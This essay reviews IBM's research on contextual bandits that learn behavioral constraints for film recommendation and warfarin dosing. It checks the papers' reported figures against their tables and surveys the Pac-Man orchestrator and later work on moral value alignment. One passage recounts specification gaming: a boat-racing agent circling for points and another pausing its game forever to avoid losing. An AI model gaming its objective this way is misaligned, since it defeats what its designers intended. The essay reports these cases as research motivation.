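Two striking sentences in the paper don't match its tables. In the film section, Bouneffouf and colleagues write that with 100,000 random examples and σ = 0.25, the program made no behavioral errors and had lower regret than the mask. The table shows an average of 4.6 errors per run over five runs, or 23 errors in 250,000 recommendations. The difference is tiny, but no setting produced both zero errors and lower regret than the mask. At σ = 0, the program made no errors, but its regret was clearly higher than the mask's.

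The warfarin discrepancy is larger. Bouneffouf and colleagues write that the program at σ = 0.25, taught with 50,000 examples, made 1,500 errors in 20,000 choices, "versus nearly 20,000 for all the other agents". No entry in the warfarin tables exceeds 5,142. If only about a quarter of the patients had both features, prescribing to every patient would cause only about 5,000 errors, so a figure near 20,000 would be impossible. The program at σ = 0 made fewer than 200 errors in every experiment, and the mask made none. The figure of 1,500 is also wrong. For 50,000 examples, the tables give 2,704.8 errors after Thompson sampling and 182.8 after random teaching. The same sentence appears in the preprint, which has tables only for the film results. The authors apparently added the warfarin tables later without revising the sentence.

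The correct figures show that, with random teaching, BCTS and the programs it outperformed all obeyed the warfarin rule far better than the authors wrote. The abstract's claim that the program obeys constraints "without significantly degrading its overall reward performance" is reasonable for films, where regret rose from 0.181 to 0.193 at σ = 0.5, but not for warfarin, where the only settings with few errors raised regret by more than 40 percent. The authors acknowledge in their discussion that the constraints sometimes had a large effect on reward.

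### Invented rules and invented ages

As in Stockholm, the teaching examples came from explicit rules, not from parents or doctors. In the 2018 demonstration paper, the authors assumed that no such table of rules exists in the real world and used one only to generate test data for the algorithm. This is a fair defence, since nobody can count a program's errors without a correct answer for each choice. But it leaves open how the program would handle a real parent's less consistent verdicts.

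The rule for films was also easy to cover with examples. Two hundred films and 100 users make only 20,000 pairs, so 100,000 random examples covered each pair five times on average. The later films were new, but the program received only each film's genres, so it couldn't distinguish a new horror film from an old one with the same genres. The users stayed the same, so the program never had to apply a rule to a child it had no verdicts about. The task was harder than necessary in one respect, because the program didn't receive the users' ages and had to learn separate weights for every twelve-year-old when one set for the whole age band would have been enough.

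Treating users as arms also changed the task. A parent wants a service that finds good films for the child, but the program in the experiment could avoid errors by sending every doubtful film to an adult. A program that never recommended anything to a child would never break the rules that protect children. The authors don't report how many recommendations the younger users received.

Bouneffouf and colleagues also do not report which users received the forbidden films. The 212 errors at σ = 0.5 would be a minor nuisance if spread over 100 users, but a serious failure if most reached the same child. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) avoids this problem by requiring the program to respect its limit in every context, since an average would let good behavior in one context make up for violations in another. However, the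 program in that work observes how much each choice counts toward the limit, which BCTS cannot do after teaching.

A more realistic film experiment was possible even in 2018. GroupLens' *ml 100k README* describes an older MovieLens collection of 100,000 ratings from 943 users, along with their ages. Real ages would have let the experiment include any conflict between what young users enjoy and what a parent might forbid. If the arms had been films, the program would have had to resolve that conflict for each child instead of passing the film to someone else.

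## The journal article of 2019 and its place in IBM's work on AI ethics

*Using multi-armed bandits to learn ethical priorities for online AI systems* came out in the July–September 2019 issue of the IBM Journal of Research and Development. Its abstract closely follows the one Balakrishnan and colleagues wrote for AAAI. They again present BCTS, along with an upper bound on its expected regret and a case study in two application domains, and again conclude that the program can respect constraints without losing much reward. They announce no new algorithm, theorem or data set. The 13-page article appears to be a journal version of the conference paper.

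The most visible change is in the title, where "ethical priorities" replaced "behavioral constraints", though the abstract still uses the older term. The word "priorities" had already appeared in the abstract of *Using Contextual Bandits with Behavioral Constraints for Constrained Online Movie Recommendation*, in the phrase "constraints and/or priorities".

### Is a priority more than a yes or no?

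A constraint sorts actions into allowed and forbidden, while a priority can rank them, as when a parent prefers documentaries to cartoons and cartoons to thrillers. The AAAI experiments used only yes/no verdicts, but Rossi told VentureBeat in 2018 that the team had also tried examples that were "things like priorities", and that these let the team be more articulate about ethical behavior.

Ranked examples could make a real difference. Suppose that films are the arms, the reward weight σ is 0.5, and the parent can either give a yes/no verdict or grade each film from 0 to 1:

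| Film | Child's enjoyment | Yes/no verdict | Grade | Score with verdict | Score with grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 0.30 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Cartoon | 0.60 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Thriller | 0.90 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Horror film | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The program recommends the thriller when it learns from verdicts, because verdicts don't show that the parent only just tolerates it, but recommends the cartoon when it learns from grades. BCTS could learn from grades unchanged, since its update accepts any number as a reward. Comparisons such as "this film before that one" would need a different update, because BCTS learns from one choice at a time.

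"Priority" can also mean that one consideration comes before another. Rossi and Mattei use the word this way when they write that people prioritize moral values over their preferences. If the parent's grades strictly came first, the program would recommend the documentary and use the child's enjoyment only to break ties. BCTS instead adds the two scores, so it picks a less permitted film whenever that film's advantage in enjoyment is more than (1 − σ)/σ times its disadvantage in permission. That factor is 3 at σ = 0.25 and one third at σ = 0.75.

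This makes it too strong to say, as Rossi (2019) did in *Building ethically aligned AI*, that the research models ethical priorities as "deontologic" constraints. A deontological constraint is a duty that holds even when breaking it would bring better results. The parent's verdicts fit this description because they don't depend on how much the child likes a film. The program's choices fit it only at low settings of σ. At higher settings they are closer to threshold deontology, in which a duty holds until breaking it would bring sufficiently better results.

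### Rossi's two routes to value alignment

Rossi's article appeared in January 2019, just before the AAAI conference. She explains value alignment as giving an AI system boundaries that reflect the values of the people it affects, while leaving it free to choose how to reach a goal within those boundaries. She describes the bandit work as one of two approaches that IBM Research had studied.

The other route, the top-down system, measures how far a person's preferences are from the ethical priorities. It writes both as CP-nets, a compact notation for conditional preferences. Each CP-net ranks the possible options, though it may leave some pairs unranked. Ten yes/no features describe 1,024 options, which form more than half a million pairs, so the researchers approximate the distance between two rankings instead of comparing every pair. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the program goes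 through the person's options in order of preference until it finds one that qualifies as a compromise under a second threshold.

This method has a weakness that BCTS avoids. Suppose a child and a parent rank ten genres identically, except that horror comes first for the child and last for the parent. They disagree on only 9 of the 45 pairs, so if the distance is the share of disputed pairs, it is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, the program would follow the child's preferences and offer horror. Agreement about the other nine genres would outweigh the one disagreement that matters. BCTS scores each choice separately, so at a low σ it would still withhold horror.

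Rossi and Mattei set out the broader research programme in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, which won a Blue Sky Idea award at the same conference. They start from "specification gaming", in which a program achieves its literal goal in a way nobody wanted. One program in a boat racing game went in circles to hit the same targets repeatedly, and another paused its game forever to avoid losing. Rossi and Mattei hoped that ethical boundaries would rule out such solutions without prescribing the right one.

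Some of the problems Rossi and Mattei list apply directly to the film recommender. One is whether systems that each stay within their boundaries also do so together. Three services that each keep to two hours an evening could still leave a child watching for six. Another is that ethical principles change over time. BCTS freezes what it learned from the parent, so it would still apply rules for a twelve-year-old when the child is fifteen. Rossi and Mattei also ask who should decide the principles, given that cultures differ, and they want consumer groups and affected communities to take part alongside researchers.

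Rossi's article also describes a project with MIT to collect data on how people switch between ethical theories. A utilitarian judges an action by its total benefits and harms, a deontologist by duties, and a contractualist by what the people affected could agree to. The plan was to build both the theories and the switching into AI systems. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2020) cites "When Is It Morally Acceptable to Break the Rules?", a 2020 workshop paper by Mattei, Rossi and seven co-authors.

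BCTS has nothing comparable, because a verdict doesn't include the reason for it. One parent may refuse a violent film because of a fixed rule against violence, and another because their child has been sleeping badly. Both give the same label, but only the second parent would change the answer once the child sleeps well again.

### Pac-Man and sequences of actions

The article next to the bandit paper in the journal extended the approach from single choices to sequences, as Rossi had promised VentureBeat. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues had released an early version, *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), the previous September. They tested their method on the video game Pac-Man, in which a player eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase the player.

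Pac-Man earns 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 for every step. Colliding with a ghost ends the game and subtracts 500 points. Two special capsules briefly frighten the ghosts, so that Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers made "do not eat ghosts" the constraint and gave the program only examples of games played that way.

The system has three parts. The first learns to score as many points as possible through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which each action also affects the situations that follow. The second uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer, from the example games, the rewards that would explain how they were played. It then learns to play for those rewards. These two parts produce two complete ways of playing, called the reward policy and the constrained policy.

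The third part, the orchestrator, is a contextual bandit with these two policies as its arms. At every step it picks one of them to make the next move. During training, its reward for a pick is

λ (r_C + γV_C) + (1 − λ)(r_R + γV_R),

where r_R is the number of points just earned and r_C the inferred reward for obeying the constraint. V_R and V_C estimate what the next position is worth in each respect, and γ discounts the future. The weight λ runs in the opposite direction to σ: at λ = 1 only the constraint counts.

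BCTS adds two scores for each action, while the orchestrator selects one policy to choose each move. Noothigattu and colleagues could have combined the two aims before training by merging the rewards or the example games. They kept the policies separate so that an observer can see which one is in control at each moment.

The reward policy averaged 1,676 points over 100 games. The constrained policy averaged 1,269 and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. The combined system switched abruptly from eating many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below to eating almost none when λ was above 0.22.

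Rough arithmetic explains most of this jump. After the researchers rescaled the inferred rewards, eating a ghost carried a penalty of about 930 and earned 200 points. The two cancel out when 930λ = 200(1 − λ), which gives λ = 0.18. The observed value differs, presumably because of the worth of later positions. Every ghost earns the same 200 points, so the penalty begins to outweigh the gain at the same λ for all of them. In the film experiment, errors rose in stages as σ increased because films differ in how much people like them.

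The tipping point also depends on how the researchers scaled the penalty. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behavior, and many different sets of rewards can explain the same games. When the researchers tested it on games played purely for points, they judged that the inferred rewards would lead to nearly the same play as the true ones. Yet on the same overall scale, the inferred bonus for winning is only about 122 points, while the real one is 500. A λ of 0.22 therefore has no meaning outside this setup.

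At moderate settings above the tipping point, the orchestrator learned to switch between policies. It used the reward policy when no ghost was frightened, since it couldn't break the rule then, and the constrained policy when one was. This behavior is sensible and easy to check, but the researchers had made it easy to learn. Apart from a constant, the only information they gave the orchestrator was the distance to the nearest frightened ghost.

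Noothigattu and colleagues argue for mixing the policies rather than always using the constrained one, because people may show well what not to do but otherwise play poorly, and their examples may leave out dangerous or tedious situations. Pac-Man is a weak test of this argument. The 97 dots and the win are worth 1,470 points, and the game takes at least 100 steps, each of which loses a point, so nobody can score more than 1,370 without eating ghosts. The constrained policy already averaged 1,269, so the orchestrator could gain only about 100 points.

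It did so well because it learned from a strong player, another program that the researchers had trained with a penalty of 1,000 points for each ghost eaten. They made 3 percent of that program's moves random to imitate human error. They acknowledge that this method is impossible in real applications, where the exact constraint is unknown and people would have to supply the examples.

The experiment also doesn't test rules about a whole sequence of actions, such as a limit on an evening's viewing. Pac-Man breaks the constraint with a single bite, and the penalty is the same each time. The method might handle such rules if designers added features such as "hours watched so far", but the researchers didn't try this.

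Two of their ideas for further work would also have helped the film recommender. They wanted to account for different people demonstrating different versions of good behavior, and to learn λ from examples. If the recommender likewise learned σ from a parent's own compromises, the parent would not need to guess where to set a slider.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues later worked on the same combination of aims without inferring values from examples. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2022), they formalize moral values on philosophical foundations and then design the environment in which the agent learns. People can inspect these values, but somebody has to be able to define them first. Mattei raised the same objection to written rules.

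### The rest of the issue and IBM's ethics programme

The two articles on learning from examples came first in an issue mostly about bias and trust. dblp's *IBM Journal of Research and Development, Volume 63* lists nine articles and no preface. Four concern bias in software or data: a method for generating fairer datasets, the AI Fairness 360 toolkit for detecting and reducing bias, a proposal by Biplav Srivastava and Rossi to rate AI systems for bias, and a way to assess how well projects manage bias. Two others deal with human services and with data analysis in personnel departments.

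The remaining article, *FactSheets*, is the most useful one to read alongside the work on the film recommender, because it covers what a buyer should know about an AI service. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues propose that suppliers publish a standard document on each service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins. They compare it to a nutrition label and would keep it voluntary at first. A FactSheet for a parental film filter could report how often the filter showed forbidden films at each slider setting, which parents cannot work out at home.

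Arnold and colleagues also warn that suppliers shouldn't be free to choose their own measures and test conditions, since they may pick flattering ones. In their survey of other industries, they note that makers of many consumer products in the United States can declare that their own products meet safety rules, but children's products must go to an approved laboratory. The same reasoning would support outside testing of a film filter for children, using real parents' judgments instead of an invented table of ages and genres.

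By 2019, IBM had been building an ethics programme for several years. Rossi joined the company in 2015 to work on AI ethics and brought together 40 colleagues to discuss it, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible ethical AI*. According to a profile by the computing society ACM, her research before and since has dealt with constraints, preferences and collective decisions. This fits IBM's technical work, which treated ethics as a problem of combining preferences with limits.

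*Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems*, a paper by the IBM research executive Banavar, set out IBM's public commitments. One was to set up an AI Ethics Board to advise on, and eventually govern, how IBM and its clients develop and use AI. Rossi has co-chaired the board since 2019 with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

The board deals with decisions that no algorithm in the issue could make, such as whether to offer a service. Rossi told Baram (2021), in *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics*, that she dislikes the term "ethical A.I.". In her view, technology is neither ethical nor unethical, and "the whole ecosystem around it" is what matters. For the recommender, that ecosystem would include the parent who teaches it, the company that sets the default for σ and whoever can move the slider.

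### From recommendations to language models

By 2024 Bouneffouf and several IBM colleagues had turned to language models, which produce text instead of choosing among a fixed set of arms. In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024), Pierre Dognin, Bouneffouf and colleagues start from the fact that an answer acceptable in one culture or situation may not be acceptable in another. In one of their examples, a company asks whether to automate its work, and efficiency may conflict with employees' well-being. They separately train several models, called Moral Value Agents, and combine their answers according to the context.

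The plan resembles the Pac-Man orchestrator, which also combines separately trained parts according to the situation. But the orchestrator lets one policy act at a time, whereas a merged answer makes it harder to see which agent contributed what. *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (2026) partly addresses this by first breaking each answer into "moral units", short passages with one moral claim each, and then selecting and combining those. This helps isolate conflicts and remove repetition. The paper leaves open whether a system needs a long list of moral values or does as well with a few distinct ones.

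*ComVas* (2024), a system that Bouneffouf and colleagues demonstrated at IJCAI, is designed to match the moral values of its end users instead of values fixed in advance. That is reasonable when an adult asks for advice, but in the film example the end user is the child, and the 2018 system was designed mainly to give the parent a separate role.

Written sources also became more important. Bouneffouf co-wrote *Alignment Studio*, a 2024 article on aligning language models with the regulations of a particular context. Varshney lists it in *Publications and Patents* alongside work on learning values from unstructured text. Outside IBM, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution sets out principles and the reasons for them, which a parent's yes or no leaves out, and keeps some firm rules for high-stakes cases.

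*An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems* (Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt, 2025) proposes a way to learn from examples how people's values depend on context. Rossi and Mattei had asked for something similar in 2018, wanting context to determine how much weight preferences and ethical principles receive.

Letting the weights vary has a drawback, however. *Accounting for Context* (2026) examines systems that combine several ethical theories and give each a credence, a degree of confidence that shifts with the context. The standard method multiplies each theory's rating of an option by that theory's credence and adds the results. When credences shift, this method can violate the weak Pareto property, which requires that if every theory ranks one option above another, the combined ranking must too.

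The same thing could happen to the film recommender if its slider were set automatically. Suppose film A scores 0.9 for enjoyment and 0.3 for permission, and film B scores 0.8 and 0.2. Film A is better on both counts, so it has the higher combined score at any fixed σ, leaving aside the random draws. But if the context set σ to 0.2 for film A and 0.8 for film B, A would score 0.42 and B 0.68, and the program would recommend the film that both parent and child like less. A designer could avoid this by using the same σ for all the films being compared, even if σ varies with the child or the time of day.
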